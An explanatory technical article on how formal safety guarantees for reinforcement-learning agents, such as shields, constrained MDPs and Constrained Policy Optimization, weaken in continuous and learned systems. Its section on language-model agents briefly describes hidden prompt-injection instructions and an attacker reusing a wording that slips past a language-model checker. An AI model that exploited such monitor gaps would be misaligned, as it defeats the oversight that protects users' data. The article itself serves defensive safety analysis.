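# How formal safety guarantees weaken when moved from small discrete models to continuous and learned systems

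## What a formal safety guarantee says, and what a finite model makes easy

A formal safety guarantee for an AI agent is a theorem that the agent will behave in a way someone has defined as safe if certain conditions hold. Researchers have proved such theorems about agents that must never enter a forbidden state, agents that must keep expected damage below a limit, and agents that should not resist shutdown.

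Many of the strongest results concern finite models small enough to list every situation and action on a sheet of paper. The agents people want to deploy rarely fit such models. Robots move through continuous space, learned systems use neural networks instead of a list, and language-model agents act by writing text. A theorem remains true when the setting changes, but its conditions may no longer hold, or its bounds may become too large to rule anything out.

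### A robot with three states

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step. "Markov" means that earlier history doesn't affect what happens next once the present state and action are known. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy through trial and error.

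A warehouse robot, for example, might have three states: floor, ledge and fallen. On the floor it can wait, which earns no reward, or work, which earns 0.5 and takes it to the ledge one time in ten. On the ledge it can retreat to the floor, which earns nothing, or work, which earns 1 and is equally likely to make it fall or return it to the floor. A fallen robot stays fallen and earns nothing. There are therefore four policies that pick one fixed action per state.

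The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward at each later step multiplied by a further factor of γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. When γ is 0.9, a robot that works on the floor and retreats from the ledge has a value of about 4.59, against 3.95 for one that works everywhere. When γ is 0.5, working everywhere has the highest value (1.02, against 0.95 for retreating), even though the robot eventually falls. Maximising reward therefore cannot replace a specification, which is the formal statement of what counts as safe. For this robot, the specification could be "never enter the fallen state".

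The robot example is in the tabular setting, where the MDP is finite and the agent stores a separate value or action probability for every state. Gridworlds, small test environments in which an agent moves between the squares of a grid, are also tabular. The ones in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) have at most 10 by 10 cells and four possible actions. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. A language-model agent is even further from the tabular setting, because its input is text and its actions are pieces of text that other software may carry out as commands.

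### How strong a guarantee can be

Every guarantee has the form "if these premises hold, this property holds". *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, stresses that guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem. The guaranteed properties come in four strengths.

Some safety guarantees hold at all times. For example, the retreating robot never falls, because from the floor it can reach only the floor or the ledge, and from the ledge it can reach only the floor.

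Other guarantees hold with a stated probability, for instance "the chance of a fall within 100 steps is at most 1 percent". These guarantees often cover a finite number of steps because, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, an event with a very low probability at every step will eventually happen.

A guarantee on average keeps an expected cost below a threshold. Constrained MDPs (CMDPs) use this form, with the agent maximising reward subject to that limit. A limit of 0.1 units of damage per run permits a robot that does 0.1 units every time, but also one that does 10 units in one run out of a hundred and none in the others. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that a limit on expected cost is the wrong target when a policy must avoid violations entirely. Limiting the expected cost is related to limiting the probability of a violation, but *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement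 Learning* (2026) notes that the two are not equivalent. If the cost counts violations, an expected count below 0.01 keeps the probability of any violation below 0.01. The converse is false, because one rare bad run can contain hundreds of violations.

Finally, some guarantees hold only in the limit of endless training. The standard example is Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with one estimated value for each pair of state and action, and adjusts the entry for the pair it has just tried. The lecture notes *Q-Learning* state that the table converges to the optimal values with probability one if the step sizes shrink at the right rate (their sum is infinite, the sum of their squares finite) and the exploring policy visits every pair infinitely often. The theorem also implicitly assumes finitely many states and actions, as the notes remark. For the warehouse robot, visiting every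 pair infinitely often includes repeatedly working on the ledge and falling, with someone putting it back each time. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) observes that many CMDP algorithms likewise ensure safety only at convergence and may violate the constraints while they learn.

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−2δ for a small δ that the user picks, every policy their algorithm runs during learning keeps its *expected* cost below the limit. The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that the true dynamics lie within a known distance of a prior model, and that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, under all the dynamics the prior model allows. Even if these assumptions hold, a single run can exceed the limit, because the theorem bounds only the average cost over runs.

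### What finiteness supplies

Proofs about finite models lean on several conveniences, often without mentioning them.

A safety check on a finite model can cover every state. It can start from the forbidden states and work backwards, adding each state from which the environment can force the agent into a forbidden one, whatever the agent does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the running time as linear in the size of the model and reports methods that handle billions of states, but cautions that real applications may need far more.

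In a small finite model, a learner can also visit every state often, since repeated trials soon cover a table of about six entries many times. But a robot whose position is a real number will almost never return to exactly the same point, so Q-learning's premise that each state is visited endlessly fails however long training lasts.

When a model has finitely many policies, a maximum exists and a computer can find it by comparing their values. Over a continuous range, there may be no best action. For example, "as fast as possible, but strictly below one metre per second" has no solution. More often, a maximum exists but nobody can compute it. Safe learning under uncertainty requires finding the worst case over all the dynamics that remain plausible, which Vignola and colleagues describe as generally intractable. Earlier methods used heuristics instead and so lost the guarantee that had justified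 them. Vignola and colleagues sample a finite number of possible dynamics, enough that one is probably close to the true dynamics, and tighten the cost limit to cover the remaining gap.

Finally, each entry in a table can be changed alone. Correcting the entry for the ledge leaves the entry for the floor unchanged. A neural network normally has far fewer parameters than there are states, and each parameter affects many states, so a correction for one state also changes the output for others. A robot that has learned to retreat may therefore stop doing so after training on something else.

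### Five changes behind the word "continuous"

People often speak of moving from "discrete" to "continuous" as if this were one step. It bundles together several changes that do different damage.

Continuous states are the mildest of these difficulties in low dimensions. If nearby states behave alike, and we can quantify how alike, a check at one point covers a small region around it, and finitely many checks cover the space. But the number of checks grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. Vignola and colleagues tested their method on a remote-controlled race car whose observation has 45 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into ten intervals would produce 10^45 cells.

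With continuous actions, such as steering angles, there is no short list of options to compare. They also change what it means to copy someone correctly, because two drivers can choose the same button but hardly ever exactly the same angle.

Allowing a robot to randomise gives it a continuum of policies, even if the environment stays the same. The warehouse robot has four deterministic policies, but if it can randomise, a policy is a pair of probabilities, one for working on the floor and one for working on the ledge. These pairs form a square with the four deterministic policies at its corners, and a theorem about the corners need not hold in the interior.

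Whether a system needs learned approximation is a separate question from whether it is continuous. Go is discrete and has finitely many positions, but there are too many to store in a table, and programs that play it well use neural networks. Some continuous systems have simple exact formulas and need no learning.

The word "continuous" is most misleading for text, because a language model emits discrete tokens (words or fragments of words) from a fixed vocabulary and reads a context of limited length. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that any such model is equivalent to a finite Markov chain, which is an MDP without the choice of actions or the rewards. With a vocabulary of size T and a context of K tokens, the chain has on the order of T^K states. A toy model with two tokens and a context of three has 14 states, and the paper prints its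 whole table of transition probabilities. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the table has about 10^9632 non-zero entries, so the 5×10^11 tokens of training data cover a negligible share of it.

*Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) argues that most of those contexts are gibberish, and that the number of valid ones is closer to T·b^(K−1), where b is the number of words that can plausibly come next. This is a fair point and a huge reduction, but with b at 10 and the context length of GPT-3, about 10^2051 contexts remain. A set of that size is still finite, as some theorems require, but the theorems are no longer usable in practice because no one can check all the states, visit them all, or change one without changing others. The chain also describes only the model. The files, websites and people that a language-model agent deals with have no list of states, and the agent's context shows only part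 of them. A rule such as "never enter the fallen state" has no obvious counterpart when the action is sending an email.

### Uniform error, average error and the simulation lemma

When a learned approximation replaces the table, we can measure its error in two ways. Uniform error is the largest error over all states, and average error is the mean over a sample. If a network is exactly right on 9,990 of 10,000 states and off by 1 on the other ten, its average error over those states is 0.001, but its uniform error is 1. Proofs often need the uniform error to be small, while training measures the average.

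*Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a typical bound of the demanding kind. If an agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, its loss compared with the best policy is at most twice the largest estimation error, divided by 1−γ. With a largest error of 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the bound is 20, while the greatest possible value is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The average error cannot simply replace the largest error here, because the learned policy may lead the agent to states unlike those in the training data. The ten bad states may be rare in the sample but common once the agent acts on its own estimates, particularly if the errors overstate the value of those states.

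A small uniform error is also not always enough. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) proves that an agent can have features that approximate the environment well everywhere and still need a number of trial runs that grows exponentially with the horizon. Han (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, reviews results in which controlling the uniform error is enough to handle the change in the states visited, but finds the approach inadequate for nonlinear approximation in high dimensions, the setting in which neural networks are used.

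The simulation lemma is the basic tool for turning an error in a model of the environment into an error in value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the original version as follows. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that in *every* state the model's expected reward is off by at most $\epsilon_R$, and that its probabilities for the next state, added up as absolute differences, are off by at most $\epsilon_T$. Then for any policy the value in the model and the true value differ by at most

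$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The square in the second term means that errors about what happens next grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose the designers of the warehouse robot believe that retreating always works, when in truth the robot falls once in a hundred attempts. The model puts 0.01 too much probability on the floor and 0.01 too little on the fall, so $\epsilon_T$ is 0.02, and $\epsilon_R$ is zero. The lemma then gives these limits, next to those from the sharper bound that Lobel and Parr derive:

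| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value | Original bound on the error | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

In the last row, the original lemma permits an error ten times larger than any value that can occur. The usual proof counts a further 2 percent of the model's probability as misplaced at every step, so over a long horizon the total exceeds 100 percent. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap, which cannot fall below zero. They also construct a pair of two-state MDPs whose values differ by exactly the new bound, so no proof from the same premises can improve on it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this that better results must come from changing what the model is trained to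 do.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents this bound alongside a version for average error. That version uses the model's error over the training data, as learning does, but adds a term for how far the policy being evaluated departs from the policy that collected the data. The bound still grows with the square of the horizon.

These are worst cases, and the robot loses much less. At γ = 0.9, the faulty retreat lowers its value from the floor by about 0.03. But the same small mistake breaks the safety property completely, because the robot that never falls in the model eventually falls in the warehouse with probability one. A bound on lost value can therefore be correct and reassuring even when an "always" guarantee no longer holds.

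### What can happen to a guarantee in a larger system

The larger system may not meet a condition of the theorem. The theorem then does not apply, and the system may be safe or unsafe. For example, the convergence proof for Q-learning requires separate table entries, so it does not cover Q-learning with a neural network. Similarly, Vignola and colleagues proved their guarantee for a statistical model called a Gaussian process but ran the race car with an ensemble of neural networks. The car stayed within its safety limit in the trials, which is experimental evidence rather than proof.

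Even when a theorem's premises hold, its bound may be vacuous, meaning that it rules out no possible value. Examples are an error of at most 9,990 on a scale that ends at 1,000, and a probability of at most 3.

A weaker guarantee may still hold. Once the model includes the true failure rate of the warehouse robot's retreat, we can no longer prove that the robot never falls, but we can still prove that its chance of falling within 100 steps is below 10 percent. Whether that is good enough depends on how bad a fall would be.

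Someone may also produce a counterexample, a concrete system in which the safety property fails. This shows that the result does not carry over in general, but the original theorem still holds. For instance, a policy that meets its cost limit in the best available model of an environment may exceed that limit in the environment itself. Vignola and colleagues found that this happened in two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart.

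## Shields: blocking unsafe actions in finite games and in continuous space

A shield checks each action an agent proposes and replaces those that could lead to a violation of the specification. For the warehouse robot, it would remove "work" from the options on the ledge and leave the rest of the policy to the learner. The proof that a shield works doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so a neural network can replace the table without weakening the guarantee. The difficulties come from having to model the environment.

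### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain how a shield is built using the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learner opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its position for three seconds to limit wear.

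The designers first write these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("at every step from now on") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. "Never overflow" becomes G(level < 100). The method covers safety specifications, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. A program translates the rules into a finite automaton, a small machine that processes the agent's steps one by one and stores only what the rules need, such as how long ago the valve last moved.

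The designers also supply an abstraction, a finite model of what the environment might do. It needs no probabilities, but it must include everything that can really happen. The abstraction replaces the real, continuous water level with a finite set of levels.

The automaton and the abstraction together define a two-player game in which the environment tries to force a violation and the agent tries to prevent one. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever. The backward search from the forbidden states finds it by removing states step by step from $W_0$, the set of states that do not yet violate a rule:

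$$W_{k+1}=\{s\in W_k:\ \text{some action leads only to states in } W_k\}.$$

Because the game is finite, the removals eventually stop, and the remaining states form the winning region. In each of these states, the shield allows exactly the actions that cannot lead out of the region. The tank's game has 602 states, and the computation takes less than a second. The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres.

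Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every run with the shield obeys the specification, both during learning and afterwards. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction would make a violation possible. In one test, a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table) learned to drive a simulated car around a block. The car never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training.

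The first of the proof's two important premises is that the abstraction is sound, meaning that it includes everything the environment can do. If 3 litres per second could flow into the tank, opening the valve at 93 litres might make it overflow. Once the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the construction counts the game as won for the agent, and the shield permits every action from then on.

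The second premise, realizability, is that a safe action must always be available. In a finite game, the algorithm itself determines whether this holds. If the starting state is in the winning region, every allowed action leads to another state in the region, which also has an allowed action. If the starting state is outside the region, no shield exists, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* advises designers to lower their safety requirements if they can.

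### A braking car on a grid

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 10 m/s, and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second. It needs 10²/(2×5) = 10 metres to stop. The obvious abstraction divides distance and speed into intervals and treats each cell of the resulting grid as one state. If a cell covers distances from 9 to 12 metres and we check only its centre, at 10.5 metres, the cell looks safe, but a car at 9.5 metres will hit the wall. A sound abstraction must therefore mark the whole cell unsafe, including the point at 11 metres where the car could still stop.

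Rounding causes bigger problems over many steps. Suppose the shield acts every 0.1 seconds, so braking reduces the speed by 0.5 m/s per step. If the speed cells are 1 m/s wide, a car at 10.9 m/s slows to 10.4 m/s and is still in the cell from 10 to 11. The abstraction therefore contains a step from this cell to itself, and the environment can choose that step every time. The car can then brake forever on the grid without slowing down, so no distance is long enough to guarantee that it stops.

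Speed cells of 0.5 m/s, with a separate cell for a stopped car, remove this loop. But if the distance cells are still 3 metres wide, the environment can move the car one cell closer to the wall at each of the 21 steps it takes to stop from just under 10.5 m/s, so the car appears to need 63 metres. With distance cells of 0.1 metres, it appears to need 12.1 metres, while the true stopping distance is about 11 metres.

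Fine cells are practical for this car because its state has only two dimensions. A drone's state has at least six (three for position and three for velocity), and dividing each of these six into 100 intervals gives 10^12 cells. Halving the cell width in every dimension multiplies that number by 64.

### Simulated transitions instead of proved ones

To define the grid's transitions, one must compute, for each cell and action, every cell that the system could reach from any of the infinitely many points in the starting cell. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* that a strategy that is safe in the grid game is also safe in the continuous system. The theorem therefore holds in continuous space, but the transitions it relies on can't always be computed. For general systems that mix nonlinear motion with sudden jumps, reachability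 is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case which cells the system can reach.

They compared two substitutes on a ball that a player must keep bouncing by hitting it at the right moments. The first, a tool called JuliaReach, computes a set guaranteed to contain every possible successor, so a shield built from it is safe by construction. The second simulates the ball from a few evenly spaced points in each cell and records the cells it reaches, so it may miss some. They tested the simulated shields on a million runs of an agent that acted at random, since a trained agent might behave well anyway and test the shield less.

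| Method | Cells | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 points per dimension | 0.9 million | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| Simulation, 4 points per dimension | 0.9 million | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run |
| Simulation, 4 points per dimension | 3.6 million | 19 min | No unsafe run |
| JuliaReach, coarser time step | 3.6 million | 24 h 30 min | Starting state judged unsafe |
| JuliaReach, finer time step | 3.6 million | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

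A million runs without a violation suggest that the chance of a violation per run is below about five in a million, but only for an agent that behaves like the one tested. A learner that earns high rewards near a missed transition could encounter it far more often.

Passing every test can be misleading, as a voltage converter in the same study shows. On a coarse grid, simulation from two points per dimension produced a shield that passed every test. Simulation from three or four points revealed transitions that the first shield lacked. Once the game included them, no safe strategy was left on that grid, so the algorithm judged the starting state unsafe.

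Even so, the simulated shields were far better than penalties. Agents that lost reward for violations became safer as the penalty grew, but never reliably safe. Having the shield in place during training also helped. In a task where one car follows another, this cut the cost by 39 percent compared with adding the shield after training and letting it choose at random among the safe actions.

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) turned the simulation method into an automatic tool. Its ball example needs a grid of 1.43 million cells, and on coarser grids the shield allows fewer actions or none at all. But the tool needed only 1,300 cells and five seconds when the ball's mechanical energy replaced its height as a coordinate.

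Energy works well as a coordinate because it stays constant while the ball is in free flight. The braking car has a similar quantity, the margin *d* − *v*²/10, where *d* is the distance to the wall in metres and *v* is the speed in metres per second. Full braking leaves the margin unchanged, and the car is safe exactly when the margin is at least zero, so a grid line can follow the boundary without rounding. But someone has to know the physics well enough to find such a coordinate.

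### Computing the safety margin

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a margin of this kind for systems where nobody can write one down. Let ℓ(*x*) be the distance from state *x* to the forbidden region, counted as negative inside it. The method looks for the closest approach to the region under the best control and the worst disturbance:

$$V(x)=\max_{\text{control}}\ \min_{\text{disturbance}}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(x(t)).$$

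States where *V* is at least zero are safe, and the shield must intervene only when *V* gets close to zero. For the braking car, *V* is exactly *d* − *v*²/10. The guarantee holds for every disturbance up to a stated size, but the designers must know that size and the equations of motion in advance. Solvers normally store *V* on a grid, so the computing resources needed still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. For this reason Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, considers the method impractical for high-dimensional systems.

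### Checking realizability without a grid of states

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) writes the rules as inequalities between real numbers. Before deployment, a solver checks whether, for every possible sensor reading and record of past steps, at least one action satisfies all the rules. During operation, the shield can pick the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed, which makes sense only when actions are continuous.

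Their main test uses a robot that drives to a target among unknown obstacles. It has 23 laser distance readings and two continuous actions, turning and moving. One rule forbids right turns when any reading is below a threshold computed from the robot's shape and largest turn. Another forbids moving farther than the distance to the nearest obstacle in its path. The modelled robot has no momentum, so rules about the next step are enough. For the braking car, the designers would have to include the stopping distance in the rule themselves.

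With these rules alone, the robot often swung back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out. Kim and colleagues therefore added a rule against repeating an action in the same place within a set number of steps. But a robot that stays in one place for long enough can run out of allowed actions. In one version of the rule, which covered the last 100 steps, none of 500 test runs reached such a dead end, but the solver found that dead ends were possible. The fact that testing missed them is a strong argument for checking realizability formally.

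Realizability is undecidable in general for rules about real numbers that refer back to earlier values. The method avoids this problem by requiring that the present state and action fully determine the next values in the rules. The designers must therefore know the safety-relevant dynamics, and these must be deterministic. The guarantee holds without exception as long as the system behaves as modeled.

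Well-trained policies collided in about 3 percent of runs without a shield and in none with it. An agent without access to its laser readings collided in 78 percent of runs, and the collision rules reduced this to zero. A CMDP method still left collisions in 5 to 9 percent of runs. However, the agent without laser readings collided again in about 1 percent of runs when the rule against repetition was added. An action that was safe according to the readings was always available, but Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles that the sensors missed, and they suggest adding more sensors.

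### Guarantees with a probability attached

When the environment is noisy or unknown, an absolute guarantee may rule out every useful action, so designers accept a small probability of violation instead. Such a limit is hard to enforce. Suppose the probability of a violation within four steps must stay below 10 percent, and one risky action causes a violation 6 percent of the time. A shield that checks at each step only whether the agent can keep its future risk below 10 percent will allow the action every time, and four uses bring the total risk to about 22 percent. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses this problem and accepts it in order to keep the shield permissive, because shields that account for past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

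Goodall's method divides the permitted risk among the steps. It starts with a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while the backup controller is running. A Gaussian process, the kind of model used in Vignola and colleagues' proof, learns the unknown dynamics. Before each action, the shield predicts the states that would follow if the agent took the action and the backup controller then took over. It allows the action if these states, including a margin for uncertainty, stay safe and end up in the invariant set. If each step carries a risk of at most 0.0001, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with a probability of at least 0.90.

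The designers don't need to know the dynamics, but they need the backup controller and its invariant set. The proof also assumes that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are correct and that the predicted states are close to normally distributed. The first assumption typically fails early in training, when the model has little data, and Goodall reports some violations in that period. By the end of training, the shielded agents had no violations in any of the ten tasks.

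The hardest of these tasks was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, meant to hop forward. The shield overrode the agent at every step. The robot stayed upright and earned the full reward for doing so, but earned nothing for moving forward. Goodall attributes this to the backup controller and the small region in which it is known to be safe. Finding larger regions for such robots is an open problem, and the method avoids much of the difficulty by assuming that a safe region is given.

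Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from sampled data instead of a backup controller. For each state and action, they estimate the probability of every next state, with a confidence interval around it. Their shield assumes the worst probabilities within these intervals. To keep risk from accumulating, it tracks a violation budget, which starts at the permitted probability *p*. At each action, the remaining budget must be divided among the possible next states so that its worst-case expected value doesn't grow. An agent that has taken a risk therefore has a smaller budget for later actions.

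The shield guarantees that the chance of a violation is at most *p* for any policy it permits, provided that the intervals contain the true probabilities. In the experiments, they do so with 95 percent confidence. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that earlier shields for learned dynamics, which rely on random simulation or on a neural network's internal representation of the environment, generally offer no such guarantee from finite data. In their tests, shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed the required safety level when data were scarce.

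The method requires a large amount of data. With 100 states and four actions, there are 40,000 possible transitions to cover. If a transition has never occurred in 100 attempts, an interval that keeps the overall confidence at 95 percent still allows it a probability of up to 13 percent. After 10,000 attempts, the limit is 0.14 percent. When data were too scarce in a version of the game Pacman, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the specification. The designers must also know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that a possible transition can have. The method also needs a finite abstraction of the environment, which may itself be infinite. For a robot with many continuous state variables, the grid again grows with the number of variables, and every cell now needs samples.

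### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools to send emails, run commands and edit files. A checker between the model and its tools can compare every call with a list of rules and block any that breaks one. This checker works as a shield and, as with other shields, its safety proof doesn't depend on what happens inside the model.

An automaton with two states, "not yet opened" and "opened", can enforce the rule that an agent must send nothing outside the company once it has opened a confidential file. Suppose the file system labels each confidential file, every outgoing message passes through the checker, and the checker compares the recipient with a list of company addresses. Then we can prove that no run breaks the rule, whatever the model writes and whatever instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. We don't have to examine the model's vast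 number of possible contexts, because the checker reads only the label and the address.

This rule is crude, however, because after opening one confidential file, the agent can't even send a client a meeting time. A more useful rule would forbid sending confidential *information*, but enforcing it requires judging whether an email contains any. Comparing strings of text won't reliably catch a paraphrase or translation, so the natural solution is to use another language model. We can still prove that the checker blocks every email this second model flags. But whether it flags the right emails is an empirical question, and at best we know its average error on a test set. If it misses 2 percent of violations and its errors are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 50 attempts will get through. An attacker can do better by finding one wording that works and reusing it.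 *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same limit for robots: a shield can keep the system out of any state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that the vision system recognises an obstacle.

Checkers of this kind also lack a model of what happens next. The shield for the water tank blocks the valve from opening at 94 litres because of what could happen in the next three seconds. A checker for shell commands has no such model of the files, programs and people that a command affects. It may allow an agent to delete an old backup and later reformat a disk, even if the two actions together destroy the only copies of someone's data. Engineers can write a rule against this combination only if they think of it beforehand.

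Realizability isn't guaranteed here even though the checker can always refuse a call, because leaving the agent to do nothing isn't always safe. If an agent has withdrawn money from one account and the checker blocks the deposit into the other, the money is in neither account. To prevent this, the checker would have to predict the problem before the withdrawal, which would require a model of the bank.

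## Constrained optimisation: keeping expected cost below a limit

To use a shield, designers must mark the forbidden states and model what leads to them. For a constrained MDP (CMDP), they only choose a cost for each step and a limit on the expected total. But nothing blocks a dangerous action before the agent takes it, so safety depends on how well the agent has learned.

### Solving the finite case exactly

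A policy π is acceptable in a CMDP if its expected discounted cost is at most *d*:

$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

For the warehouse robot with γ = 0.5, working everywhere earns the most. If a fall has a cost of 1, this policy has an expected cost of about 0.047. With a limit of 0.02, the robot can work on the ledge only some of the time.

Finding the right proportion looks awkward, because working on the ledge more often also changes how often the robot gets back there. The trick is to choose different unknowns. Let *x*(*s*,*a*) be the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. Theorists call these numbers, up to a scaling factor, the occupation measure. Total reward and total cost are simply weighted sums of them, and the best policy solves

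$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a)\le d,$$

$$\sum_a x(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s'.$$

The last line requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there, μ(*s*′), plus the arrivals from elsewhere. The objective and constraints are all linear, so a standard linear-programming solver finds the exact optimum. The optimal policy for the robot is to work always when it is on the floor and 42 percent of the time when it is on the ledge. This policy uses the whole allowance of 0.02 and earns 0.983, compared with 0.952 for always retreating.

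The program needs the true transition probabilities and has one unknown for every pair of state and action. This is workable for the robot but not for the race car, which has 45 sensor readings.

Even the exact solution allows disasters. The robot that works on the ledge 42 percent of the time eventually falls with probability one. It meets the limit only because later falls are discounted. At γ = 0.5, a fall after ten steps counts about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. Averaging cost over runs also allows rare disasters. If a collapsed shelf has a cost of 10,000, a warehouse with 1,000 runs a day can have one collapse every ten days and still meet a limit of 1 per run.

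### Putting a price on cost

Without a list of states, most methods turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian method charges the agent λ for each unit of cost and maximises

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),$$

where $J_R$ is the expected discounted reward. For a fixed price this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward, and neural networks can do that. The algorithm then raises the price while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below.

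Finding the penalty automatically is better than guessing it. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle wider than its safe area. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot incurred huge costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

However, the learner can break the limit while the Lagrange multiplier is still changing. For the warehouse robot, the correct multiplier is about 1.52. At lower values the best policy is always to work on the ledge, which breaks the limit, and at higher values it is always to retreat. A learner that keeps adjusting the multiplier will switch between these two policies. It may meet the limit on average over training, but half of its policies could be unsafe.

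### Constrained Policy Optimization and its bound

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay within the limit, not just the final one. Their algorithm, CPO, improves a neural-network policy through many small updates. Before each update, it must estimate the new policy's expected cost using only data from the old one.

CPO therefore replaces the true cost of a candidate policy π with a surrogate that the old policy $\pi_k$'s data can estimate:

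$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\ a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d.$$

Here $A_C(s,a)$, the cost advantage, is the expected extra cost if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then returns to the old policy. The average runs over the states that the old policy visits and the actions that the new policy would choose there.

The surrogate leaves out the interaction between changes that make each other worse. Suppose a robot enters a narrow aisle in 10 percent of its runs and damages something on 10 percent of those visits, so the expected damage is 0.01 per run. If an update doubles both rates, the true expected damage rises to 0.04, but the surrogate gives 0.03 because it applies the old risk to the extra visits and the doubled risk only to the original number of visits.

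The error is small if the policy changes little, so CPO also keeps each update inside a trust region. The average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, must stay below δ. A δ of 0.01 is about the difference between choosing an action 50 percent and 57 percent of the time. But because the limit applies to the average over states, the policy could go from choosing an action half the time to always choosing it in about 1.4 percent of the states it visits, if it changed nothing elsewhere.

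Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an update satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the size of the new policy's expected cost advantage in the state where it is largest. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and $\epsilon_C$ = 1, the permitted excess is

$$\frac{0.1414\times 0.99\times 1}{0.0001}\approx 1{,}400.$$

If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound is vacuous. It is still vacuous with a shorter horizon, because at γ = 0.9 the permitted excess is 12.7 and the largest possible total cost is 10.

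The bound depends on $\epsilon_C$, and at γ = 0.99 it becomes informative once that term falls below about 0.07. But $\epsilon_C$ is a maximum over all states, which nobody can measure in a continuous space from a sample of runs. Shrinking the trust region would also tighten the bound, but to bring the excess down to 1, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹, two million times smaller, and learning would practically stop. Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that respects the limit strictly, by adding a margin that grows with the change in the policy. They then replace it with the trust region because the strict update's steps would be too small.

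The implemented algorithm departs further from the theorem. It replaces the reward and the surrogate cost with linear approximations, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. It estimates all of them from sampled runs, and it solves a large system of equations only approximately. If the resulting step breaks the estimated constraint, the algorithm shortens it. If no step satisfies the constraint, it takes a step chosen only to reduce cost. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues also add a safety factor by training a model to predict whether the agent will soon enter an unsafe state and counting that risk as additional cost.

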